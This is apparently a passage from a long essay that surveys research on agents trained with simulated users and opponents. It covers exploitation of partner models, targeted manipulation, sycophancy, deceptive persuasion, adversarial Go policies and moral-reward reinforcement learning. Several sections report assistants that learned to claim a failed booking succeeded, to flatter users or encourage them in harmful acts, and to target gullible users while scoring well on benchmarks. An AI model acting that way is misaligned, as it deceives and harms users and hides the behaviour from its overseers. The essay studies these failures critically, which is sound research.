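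On WildBench, the assistant trained on the fitted simulator improved a good deal on requirements for neutrality and cultural sensitivity, such as keeping a polite tone with a confused user or giving a balanced account of a company. This is the nearest thing to a moral result, but good manners of this kind are a social skill that dishonest people can also have.

Other moral situations were missing from the simulated world. The only person in it was the user, so if a user wanted a letter that blamed a colleague for a mistake, nobody played the colleague. Both Suh and colleagues and Naous and colleagues removed conversations flagged as toxic before fitting their simulators, which is sensible for most purposes but gives the assistant little practice with abusive users. And because Suh and colleagues' conversations ended after at most five exchanges, no simulated user returned a month later to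 report harm from the advice, such as losing his job.

The training also did not reward an assistant for telling users something they did not want to hear. An assistant can raise its score by pleasing or even manipulating the simulated user. Making that user more realistic would not necessarily prevent this, because real people often enjoy flattery.

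## Agents that exploit simulated opponents

An agent exploits its partner model when it gains reward from quirks or weaknesses of the simulated others that real people do not share, or that it ought not to use. For example, a simulated customer might give extra hints whenever the agent words a question in a certain way. An agent that relies on this will do worse with real customers, who give no such hints. An assistant that learns to flatter its simulated users is also exploiting its partner model, but because flattery works on real people too, the assistant will use it on them successfully and do harm.

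### Why reward maximisation leads to exploitation

Training raises the agent's average return with the partners that the designers supply:

J(π) = Σ w(p) · G(π, p)

The sum runs over the partners p, where w(p) is how often a partner appears in training and G(π, p) is the average return that the policy π earns with that partner. The policy with the highest J is the best response to this particular collection of partners. The formula doesn't account for people in general, and it accounts for how the partner fares only if the designers put that into the reward. If the agent can gain reward by exploiting a partner's weakness, doing so raises J, and training strengthens the habit as it would a skill.

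*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a controlled example. An agent practised service tasks, such as changing an order, with a language model playing the user. A program checked whether the shop's records ended up correct, so the agent could not earn reward by flattering a judge. The researchers set the simulated user's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to 0.1 in one run, which made it very predictable, and to 1.0 in another. The agent trained with the predictable user earned more reward, and earned it sooner. But when a different language model played the user, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with the original simulator stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it.

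The researchers call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew favourable replies. Ordinary overfitting would produce similar curves, so the label may be too strong. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) similarly warns that simulated users who agree with an agent's mistakes can teach it to seek approval instead of completing the task.

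### A prober in the prisoner's dilemma

Exploitation doesn't require a badly made simulator. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The first number in each cell is the learner's payoff:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

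Suppose a learner plays ten rounds with each of many simulated opponents. Some are copiers, which cooperate in the first round and then repeat the learner's last move. The others are defenceless and always cooperate. A learner that always cooperates earns 30 points with either kind.

A prober defects in round one and cooperates in round two. If the opponent defects in round two, the prober cooperates from then on. Otherwise, it defects for the rest of the game.

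| Opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 to 10 | Prober's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 5 | 0 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 29 |
| Always cooperates | 5 | 3 | 8 × 5 = 40 | 48 |

Compared with steady cooperation, which earns 30 points, probing loses 1 point against a copier and gains 18 against a defenceless opponent. If a fraction q of opponents are defenceless, the prober averages 29 + 19q points. It therefore does better than the steady cooperator unless at least 18 in 19 opponents, or about 95 per cent, retaliate. Each victim ends up with 3 points instead of 30, so it loses 27 points while the prober gains only 18.

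Longer games make probing more attractive. With n rounds, probing raises the agent's expected score when q is above 1/(2n − 1), which is 1 in 199 for a hundred rounds. Repeated dealings raise the value of finding a victim, although people often expect them to encourage cooperation because a cheat has more to lose. A probe loses only one point against the copier because the copier readily forgives. It would lose far more against opponents that never forgave.

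A learner that could count rounds would also defect in round ten, when a copier can no longer respond. That raises the cooperator's total to 32 and the prober's total with copiers to 31, which moves the threshold only slightly, to 1 in 17.

The prober has learned to be decent only to opponents that can retaliate. An observer who watched it play copiers would see one lapse and then nine rounds of cooperation. More training would not correct this behaviour, because it earns more against these opponents than steady cooperation does.

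### Finding the susceptible users

Language models can learn something very similar. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small, safety-trained assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant failed to book a ticket but learned to report a successful booking, because the user could not see the failure. In other settings it learned to agree with extreme political views, to leave out the risks of something a user was considering, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

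At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy-style conversations so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes described the minority as gullible or over-dependent on the assistant, and the others as independent. Even when the minority made up only 2 per cent of users, the assistant learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. It could also learn this when the notes didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

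Two per cent is well below the 5 per cent at which probing becomes worthwhile in the ten-round game, where the prober has to risk a point with every opponent to find out who is defenceless. Williams and colleagues' assistant could tell from the notes which users were susceptible without risking anything, so even one such user in a thousand would be worth finding. A chatbot that remembers its users' earlier conversations is in much the same position.

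The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the assistant's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had another language model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lie, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

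The researchers built the susceptibility into the simulated users and tested no real people, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Five months after the paper appeared, however, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and the company began withdrawing it three days after releasing it. OpenAI thinks the reward based on these ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's own evaluations and users in a small trial had liked it, though some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off".

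OpenAI described a change in the model's general manner and did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people. A later experiment helps to explain why training sometimes leads a model to target such people and sometimes changes how it treats everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be empathetic, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50 per cent. They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide whether the poster was at fault.

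When the model could not tell what users wanted, it became more willing to take everyone's side. For every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, it absolved 3 to 4 per cent more of the posters whom readers had found at fault. With no validation-seekers, its rate of absolution did not change. It could still distinguish the guilty from the innocent as well as before, but it absolved both more readily. Asking for honesty made little difference. Absolution of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they did not.

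When users' goals were stated during training, the results matched those of Williams and colleagues. The model sided with validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and absolved other at-fault posters less often than the untrained model did. So a bad habit mostly harms the users who reward it if the agent can identify them, and otherwise affects all users to some degree. As in the earlier study, Zhang and colleagues found that the usual benchmarks did not detect the change. Their main experiments used one small model, and the people in the Reddit posts never replied, but the comparison between visible and hidden goals is clean.

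### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

In these experiments the assistant needed only to please its user, whereas a seller or a politician has to be more persuasive than a rival. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how training for this kind of competition affects a model's honesty. It used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, and three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions for each of 1,024 items. Twenty simulated people, each with a different life story, commented on both versions and chose one. Training then made the model more likely to write the version that the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

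With text feedback, the trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked messages about 1,024 new items for five kinds of misconduct. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
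|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| False claims in social-media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which made fewer false claims after training. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model described a "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

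The study's best-known figures make the effect look larger and neater than it was. The 188.6 per cent rise in social-media disinformation was an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The run with that sales gain had a 5.7 per cent rise in deception. The election figures combine one model's votes with the other model's misconduct.

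El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. The trained models again won more contests and showed more populism and misrepresentation, but the other results were mixed. Across both models and both training methods, misconduct rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 for the audience with life stories. The study is therefore good evidence that competition for approval can make a model less honest, but weaker evidence that it generally does.

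Deception was also not the main reason the trained models won. Llama's misleading pitches increased by 0.3 percentage points while its share of sales contests won rose by 5.9, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for the check to flag. But nothing in the training discouraged the lies. The simulated customers, like the opponents who always cooperate, had no way to retaliate. They saw the two pitches but not the product description, so they could not catch a false claim, and each contest ended before any customer could receive the watch case and find that it was made of a different material.

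Human participants also preferred the trained Llama's pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), almost exactly the rate in simulation. Many of the assistants trained on simulated users transferred less well to people. But like the simulated customers, the participants did not receive the product. El and Zou acknowledge that such training might be less harmful with real customers, who have other sources of information and can punish fabrication.

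### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Games give the clearest evidence of how narrow a best response can be. Self-play agents in Overcooked and in traffic simulators had already overfitted to their training partners, but they were mostly just clumsy with unfamiliar ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents solely to beat KataGo, which had learned by self-play and was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They froze KataGo's network and let the agents play against it repeatedly, with access to its evaluation of any position.

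Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, the strongest attacker won all 1,048 games. It still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any person. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise until too late. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, so its success against KataGo does not reflect general skill at Go.

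Go is a two-player, zero-sum game, in which a strategy that no opponent can beat does exist. Researchers measure how far a policy falls short of it by its exploitability:

exploitability = (what the best response earns against the policy) − (what it would earn against perfect play)

Idealised self-play reduces exploitability to zero. In practice, self-play removes only the weaknesses that the learner happens to discover in games against itself, and KataGo had evidently never discovered this weakness in a vast number of games. OpenAI Five lost ten straight games to a single team for the same reason.

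### Training against exploiters

One remedy is to include exploiters in training. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, trained in a league with several kinds of agent. The main agents learned to play well against every agent in the league. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole. An exploiter didn't need to be good at StarCraft in general. Once it found a weakness, the main agents played against it repeatedly until they learned to defend themselves.

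A league can remove only the weaknesses that its exploiters find, and there may always be more. After the attack on KataGo became public, its developers added positions from it to the self-play games, and the new networks defended well against the original attacker. But according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a modified attacker won 47 per cent of its games against a network from 2023, and another won 56 per cent against one from May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. Conversation offers far more ways to cheat than Go, which has fixed rules and a few hundred possible moves per turn.

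The other common precaution is to test agents with partners they have never met. A simple way to do this is to pair agents from separate training runs, as researchers did in Overcooked. Melting Pot, a set of tests for reinforcement-learning agents, goes further by separating the rules of a situation from the background population, so that researchers can change either. The Concordia contest for language-model agents used the same design. Smith and colleagues explain that each agent was tested in two roles. As a "resident", the agent and its copies formed the majority, with a few outsiders among them. When the outsiders were selfish, this tested whether the group's cooperation survived free riders. As a "visitor", the agent was in a minority among strangers and had to work out their customs. The strangers included naive altruists, stubborn players, and players who cooperated only if others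 did.

This is a good test of cooperative skill, and an agent that had only learned its training partners' habits would do badly in it. But it would probably not detect a prober. The designers chose situations in which an agent can reach its own goal only if others gain too, and they scored it by how many players cooperated. A naive altruist is safe there because the agent would gain nothing by exploiting him. To show how an agent treats the defenceless, the test would have to include players whom the agent could exploit safely and profitably.

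### Extortion that ends in cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vulnerability of learners. It studies a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection earns nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. The researchers first trained an agent against many different simple programmed opponents, each of which chose its moves at random with odds that depended only on the previous round. The agent did not know in advance which opponent it faced, so to do well it had to work out the opponent's habits during the game and adjust to them.

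That ability to adapt made the agent easy to extort. The researchers froze it and trained a second agent against it. An agent that always adapts to whatever scores best is a naive learner, because it ignores the possibility that its opponent is controlling what scores best. The second agent learned to do this by punishing and rewarding the first so that its best reply was to cooperate more and more, while the second agent kept the larger share. With one training method, the extortioner earned about 1.25 points per round, more than it could have earned from honest cooperation.

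Then they trained two extortioners against each other. Each tried to push the other into cooperating, and each could be pushed, so both became more cooperative, at first within single games and later from one game to the next. In the full experiment, which combined these steps, learning agents played half their games against each other and half against random programmed opponents. They ended up cooperating reliably with one another, even though each agent's only reward was its own score.

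Cooperation also depended on two conditions. When the researchers trained agents only against each other, or told them at the start of each game whom they were facing, the agents ended in mutual defection. Not knowing the opponent mattered because agents that had to find out what kind of opponent they had remained adaptable, and so open to pressure from the other side. In the step with two extortioners, one of the two training methods was also unstable, and some pairs later returned to defection.

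How these agents treated everyone else matters more for moral experience. In games recorded early in training, a learning agent mostly defected once it had identified an opponent as a programmed one that did not reciprocate. As Weis and colleagues argue, this is evidence that the agents had learned to recognise their opponents, but it is also how the prober behaves. Half the training games continued to reward this behaviour, so there is little reason to expect that it later disappeared. The agents' cooperation with each other did not extend to players that could not punish defection.

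### Robustness and goodwill

Robustness to exploitation concerns what others can do to an agent. Goodwill concerns what the agent does to others when it could get away with something worse. A small change to the prober shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose that after an opponent has punished it, the prober cooperates in round three and from round four on copies the opponent's last move. Three policies then score as follows over ten rounds:

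| Policy | Against a constant defector | Against a copier | Against someone who always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Copy the last move | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Improved prober | 8 | 29 | 48 |

The improved prober is almost as hard to exploit as the copier, but it exploits defenceless opponents, whereas the copier treats them well. The copier therefore forgoes 18 points that the prober takes, and a learner that maximises its own score will count those points as a loss. League training would improve the steady cooperator by turning it into something like a copier, but it gives no agent a reason to forgo the 18 points.

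Robustness can still support goodwill. If a kind agent loses heavily to every cheat, training on its own score will remove the kindness, so a disposition to treat others well needs some protection to survive. Robust opponents also protect weaker ones. When more than 18 in 19 can retaliate, an agent that probes its opponents loses more than it gains on average, so the few who can't retaliate are protected too. But this protection lasts only while the agent cannot tell them apart, and Williams and colleagues found that a few words in a user's profile can be enough for it to do so. The people who most need goodwill, such as those who are confused or very lonely, are often the easiest to recognise.

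A direct test of goodwill gives the agent a chance to help someone at its own expense, with no possibility of reward or revenge. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built such a test for leading language models, since superseded. An agent can collect a small reward for its own work, or give that up and pay to uncover a hidden danger to another agent, which it can then warn. The other agent's behaviour is scripted. If k is the cost of looking and α is the helper's share of the benefit, helping is in the helper's own interest only when

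α > 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.10, for example, helping earns the two agents 1 point in total but takes 0.45 points from the helper. This benefits the pair however they split the point, but the helper comes out ahead only if its share is above 45 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own interest, never helping just below the boundary and always helping just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46 per cent of the decisions where helping meant a loss to itself, and Claude Fable 5 in 98 per cent. All three had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so the helpers had not simply miscalculated. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Understanding which choice benefits oneself is separate from wanting to help, and a test of skill or robustness does not measure whether an agent is willing to help.

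Even this evidence for goodwill has limits. Fable 5 helped at a loss to itself more consistently than the other models when a script played the other agent, but it almost stopped helping when Malenfant had a second copy of the model play that role. It then helped in only 6 per cent of cases when helping reduced its reward by 0.15, and never when helping reduced it by 0.40. It may have doubted that its partner would do its part, which was necessary for the largest reward.

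## Moral rewards in simulated social dilemmas

Malenfant measured language models' existing willingness to help. Other researchers have tried to produce such a willingness by rewarding agents for moral conduct instead of for winning or pleasing a user. Most of their simulated worlds are tiny, but their experiments are the most direct tests of whether agents can learn moral dispositions from simulated experience.

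### Five definitions of good conduct

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired simple learners in a prisoner's dilemma of 10,000 rounds. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, and mutual defection earns each 2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. A selfish learner trained on these points. For the moral learners, one of five formulas replaced the points as the reward:

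- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' points.
- **Deontological** (based on duty): −5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
- **Equality:** 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two players' points.
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
- **Mixed virtue:** half the equality reward, plus half a point for cooperating.

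The last three are meant to represent virtue ethics. The utilitarian reward amounts to OpenAI Five's full team spirit, extended to the opponent. The deontological reward depends on the previous round, but a table can show what most of the others pay for each outcome:

| Learner, opponent | Game points | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
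| Cooperates, defects | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defects, defects | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, a selfish learner earns one point more by defecting, and a utilitarian learner earns one point more by cooperating. The reward formulas therefore already determine how these learners should behave, and training only has to find that behavior. This was a small task because each learner observed only the two moves of the previous round. That gives four situations with two possible moves in each, so eight numbers were enough to describe everything a learner had learned.

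Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times. By the end, the selfish learner always defected. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed learners always cooperated with one another and with the selfish learner, which exploited them in every run. The equality part of its reward did not protect the mixed learner, because cooperating against a defector earned it 0.7 (0.2 for equality and 0.5 for kindness), while defecting earned only 0.5.

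Oddly, the deontological learner cooperates with a defector even though its rule allows it to defect. Both moves earn 0 in that situation, so its cooperation may reflect only how the program broke ties.

The equality learner behaved worst of the five. It defected against the selfish learner, exploited the other moral learners in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, and ended in mutual defection with another equality learner half the time. Its reward is 1 for mutual defection as well as for mutual cooperation. Tennant and colleagues found that it slowly became cooperative in longer runs, but in the runs they compared, it produced less equality than the learners whose moral rewards ignored equality.

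The experiments also included two games in which selfishness is rewarded less reliably. In one, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and the selfish learner reached mutual cooperation with most of the moral learners in over 40 per cent of runs. An agent can therefore have a good record of cooperation because of a game's payoffs, without having a moral disposition.

Unlike the prober, the kind learner treats defenceless opponents well, but it is defenceless itself. Tennant and colleagues suggest mixing selfish and moral rewards to make such agents harder to exploit.

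### A language model in the prisoner's dilemma

Language models know a good deal about morality before any such training, but they don't always act on it. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played repeated games with a moral context, and often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, applied moral rewards to Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. The model played the prisoner's dilemma, mainly against tit for tat, a program that repeats the other player's last move. The instructions called the moves "action1" and "action2" and did not name the game, so that the model could not rely on text about it from its training data.

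The model learned to defect when its reward was the game's points, and to cooperate when it received the utilitarian reward. The deontological reward was a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated, and the model trained on it almost stopped making that move. A fourth version received the game's points minus the deontological penalty. Averaged over five runs, it cooperated and defected about equally often, but it also learned to avoid defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated.

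All this took only 1,000 batches of five rounds, which a person taking ten seconds a round would finish in about 14 hours. OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of experience because an action in Dota may affect the result only many minutes later. Here the reward immediately showed whether each move was right or wrong, so massive parallel practice could add little.

To see whether a model could unlearn selfish habits, Tennant and colleagues trained it on the game's points for 500 batches and then on a moral reward for another 500. It unlearned its selfish play "to some extent", but by the end of training it still cooperated less than a model trained only on the moral reward, though it had received only half as much moral training. The two played similarly in later tests.

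Those tests used the prisoner's dilemma and four other two-player games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that moved at random. In all five games, the deontological model almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. Nobody was scoring its conduct any more, and a random opponent does not retaliate, so in the prisoner's dilemma the model passed up points it could safely have taken. This is good evidence that a moral reward can produce a disposition that outlasts the reward, at least where the choice is between two words.

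The utilitarian model generalized less well to other games. It cooperated in almost every game, even one where the players had to defect to earn the highest joint total. It had apparently learned to cooperate, which had produced the most good in training, but not to work out what would produce the most good in a new situation. The models' learning was also partly tied to the action labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models behaved differently because they could not reason about the familiar words in reverse.

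*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses formulas from economics to calculate what a selfish agent and a morally motivated agent would choose, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on the resulting examples without having it play the games. The designers set how much morality counts by choosing a number between 0 and 1.

### Rewarding the reasoning

An agent can cooperate for bad reasons, but Aristotle held that a just person must choose just acts for their own sake. Some researchers therefore reward the reasoning a model writes before it acts, although this reasoning is only indirect evidence of a motive.

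In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. For each one, they had Claude Sonnet 4 argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and choose one of two actions each time. They then trained a smaller language model with rewards for both the choice and the reasoning. On dilemmas it had not seen in training, its alignment with the target theory, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

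Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared rewards for actions with rewards for reasoning. The models again played the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, with this reward:

R = R_game + 0.5 × R_moral

In one condition, R_moral scored the move, as in the version of Tennant and colleagues' experiment that combined game points with a penalty. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a judge and scored the model's reasoning from 0 to 4. It considered whether the reasoning followed duty-based ethics, was of good quality, and supported the move, and whether the model seemed to be aiming for a high score.

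Singh then tested the models on 205 short stories with four possible actions each, sometimes adding instructions that pressed the model to set its scruples aside. A research group had scored every action for harm, deception and similar faults, with 0 as the best score. These are the averages for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters:

| Training | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure |
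|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random rewards | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Game points and action score | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Game points and reasoning score | 0.045 | 0.030 |

All the trained models in the table had faced similar pressure in a quarter of their training episodes. The model trained with random rewards did not benefit from this, so exposure alone does not explain the improvement. In an earlier comparison without such exposure, the two moral rewards worked about equally well in the largest model. Pressuring the model by asking it to play a ruthless fictional character still worked fairly often after either kind of moral training.

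Practice in a game with two moves changed a model's choices in stories about medicine or corruption, which is impressive. The result for action scores is also puzzling, because the large model cooperated in over 95 per cent of rounds before any moral training, and by Singh's count only 10 of its 3,040 training responses qualified for a positive action score. Singh acknowledges that a rare reward with no moral content might have had some of the same effect, but did not test one.

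After the moral training, the large model was harder to persuade to behave badly, but its moral judgments agreed less often with the benchmark's answers. On 200 questions about whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable, its accuracy fell from 78 to 66.5 per cent.

Singh also says that nobody validated the judge against human moral judgments. The model may have drifted towards the judge's own verdicts, and the advantage of reasoning scores over action scores may partly come from imitating the judge. Those verdicts may also be unstable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites studies in which language models gave different verdicts on the same dilemma from one sample to the next, and in which small changes of wording added to the instability. Singh set the judge's randomness to zero, which deals with the variation between samples but not the sensitivity to wording.

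### Courage in BridgeWorld

Tennant's rewards mark individual moves as good or bad. Stenseke, who had earlier proposed virtue ethics as a blueprint for moral machines, instead built agents whose character traits develop with experience. A hundred of them live on an island in a simulated world called BridgeWorld and cross a bridge every day to look for food on one of four other islands. They can ask each other where the food is, beg for a share, or call for help if they fall into the water.

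Each agent has three traits, courage, generosity and honesty, measured from −1 to 1. The scale follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes, so for courage −1 is cowardice and 1 is recklessness. When a trait produces an act, learning strengthens the trait if the act serves the goal the designer chose for the agent, and weakens the trait if it doesn't.

Populations with a selfish goal had the highest death rate. Those whose goal combined selfish and selfless concerns had the lowest, and it fell further when agents could copy the traits of more successful ones. A third goal was to receive praise and avoid blame from other agents. Agents praised one another for honesty, rescues and sharing. Populations with this goal did only marginally better than those whose agents learned nothing and whose traits changed only through deaths and births. They did worse when agents copied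 the most praised among them.

Stenseke's explanation is that praise encouraged self-sacrifice in a harsh world, and the rules for rescues show how. The stronger the current, the less likely a rescue is to succeed, and if it fails both agents drown. With a probability of success p, an attempt costs 2(1 − p) lives on average, while ignoring the call costs one. Trying therefore saves lives only when p is above one half. If all strengths of current are equally likely and somebody is always near enough to help, the averages are:

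| Behaviour | Deaths per fall |
|---|---|
| Never attempt a rescue | 1 |
| Always attempt a rescue | 1 |
| Attempt it only when success is more likely than failure | 0.75 |

A population that always jumps into the water loses as many lives as one that never does. The best setting for courage is exactly 0, halfway between the extremes. The agents could have learned this from their experience with the water, but pursuing praise made them too courageous.

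### Hunter-gatherers with fixed moral types

Stenseke's agents start with random traits and adjust them. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead gave each agent a fixed moral type, which its children inherited unchanged. Language models played eight hunter-gatherers, two of each type. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who returned the favour, kin-focused agents helped only relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody. Before acting, each agent had to check that the action fit its type.

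The agents hunted, shared food, talked, robbed, fought and had children for up to 80 steps. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at the end:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
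| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable. Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12 and selfish agents in 4, which broadly supports this. But in the setting with the most runs, kin-focused agents did best, and reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. The other settings had only four runs each.

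The simulation helps explain why some types of agent failed. When food was scarce, selfish agents recognised one another as competitors and attacked. When agents could not see one another's types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative stranger for a selfish one, while universal agents did not need to judge anyone before helping.

Zhou and colleagues say that individual behaviour comes from following instructions, so none of this is moral learning. The experiment can show which ready-made dispositions survive under given conditions, but not which of them are good. The success of kin-focused agents when resources are plentiful, for example, is not an argument for favouritism. Designers who used survival to select an agent's moral character would get whichever character the simulated conditions favoured.

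### Where the moral content comes from

In all these experiments, someone decided what would count as good before the first episode. Tennant and colleagues wrote it into formulas, Singh left it to a judge, and Stenseke set a goal. This is the main objection to the idea that simulated experience could teach morality, because more simulated years can teach an agent to apply a moral standard but not whether the standard is right.

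The mathematics of training makes the point precisely. Let w be the moral reward that the designers chose, and V_w(π) the total that a policy π earns under it. Tennant and colleagues measure their language models by moral regret, the gap between the best possible total and the actual one:

regret_w(π) = max V_w − V_w(π)

Experience helps to shrink this gap, but both terms depend on w, and no experience of the game can show that w itself is mistaken. Against an opponent who always defects, the utilitarian and kindness rewards favour cooperating, the equality reward favours defecting, and the deontological reward permits either. Each learner can reach zero regret under its own formula, but further play would not resolve the real disagreement between the formulas about whether people owe anything to those who wrong them.

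An and Du's results illustrate this with a language model, which the same dilemmas and algorithm can make either utilitarian or deontological. Their annotators had disagreed about all of these dilemmas. An and Du then used the larger model's answers about what each theory requires as the correct ones.

The objection also applies in a richer environment. MACHIAVELLI is a collection of 134 text adventures in which annotators have labelled the available actions for deception, killing, theft and other wrongs. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents on ten of them. An agent trained only for points committed 62 per cent more violations than one that chose at random. Another agent was trained with an "artificial conscience", a network that brought human judgments into the training by predicting which actions were harmful and lowering their value. It committed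 only 6 per cent more violations than the random agent and still earned 93 per cent of the first agent's points. But the paper's own method, which adjusts an agent's choices after training, can steer it towards the labelled wrongs as easily as away from them, and can even reverse the effect of the artificial conscience.

Learning to apply a standard is still a substantial part of moral learning. Most people already agree that they should help a drowning stranger, but they lack a sense of when an attempt will make things worse. Simulation can also expose a bad standard to its designers. Stenseke could see that praise for every rescue did not save lives, and Tennant and colleagues could see that their equality reward produced less equality than their other rewards. In both cases, however, a person noticed the failure by comparing the result with something the agents were not trained to pursue.

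### Correction by parents and peers

Children also learn right and wrong largely from other people's corrections. If moral learning couldn't come from an outside source, children couldn't learn morality from their upbringing. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that external feedback is not a defect in itself.

But many people correct a child, and their judgments are partly independent. A boy whose father laughs at cruelty may have a teacher who doesn't, and the children he hurts can object to things that no adult thought to forbid. A single judge or formula repeats the same mistake in every episode. Children also grow up to dispute the standards they were taught, and sometimes persuade their parents, whereas Tennant's and Singh's models could not dispute their reward. Letting the models rewrite it would not obviously help, since the easiest reward to maximise is one given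 for any behaviour.

Children may not depend entirely on correction either. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are born with moral dispositions. The nearest equivalent for a language model is what it learns from human writing, which probably helps explain why Singh's large model cooperated so readily before its moral training. Human writing is therefore a possible source of moral content besides the designer's reward, but it also lies outside the simulation, and running more episodes does not add to it.

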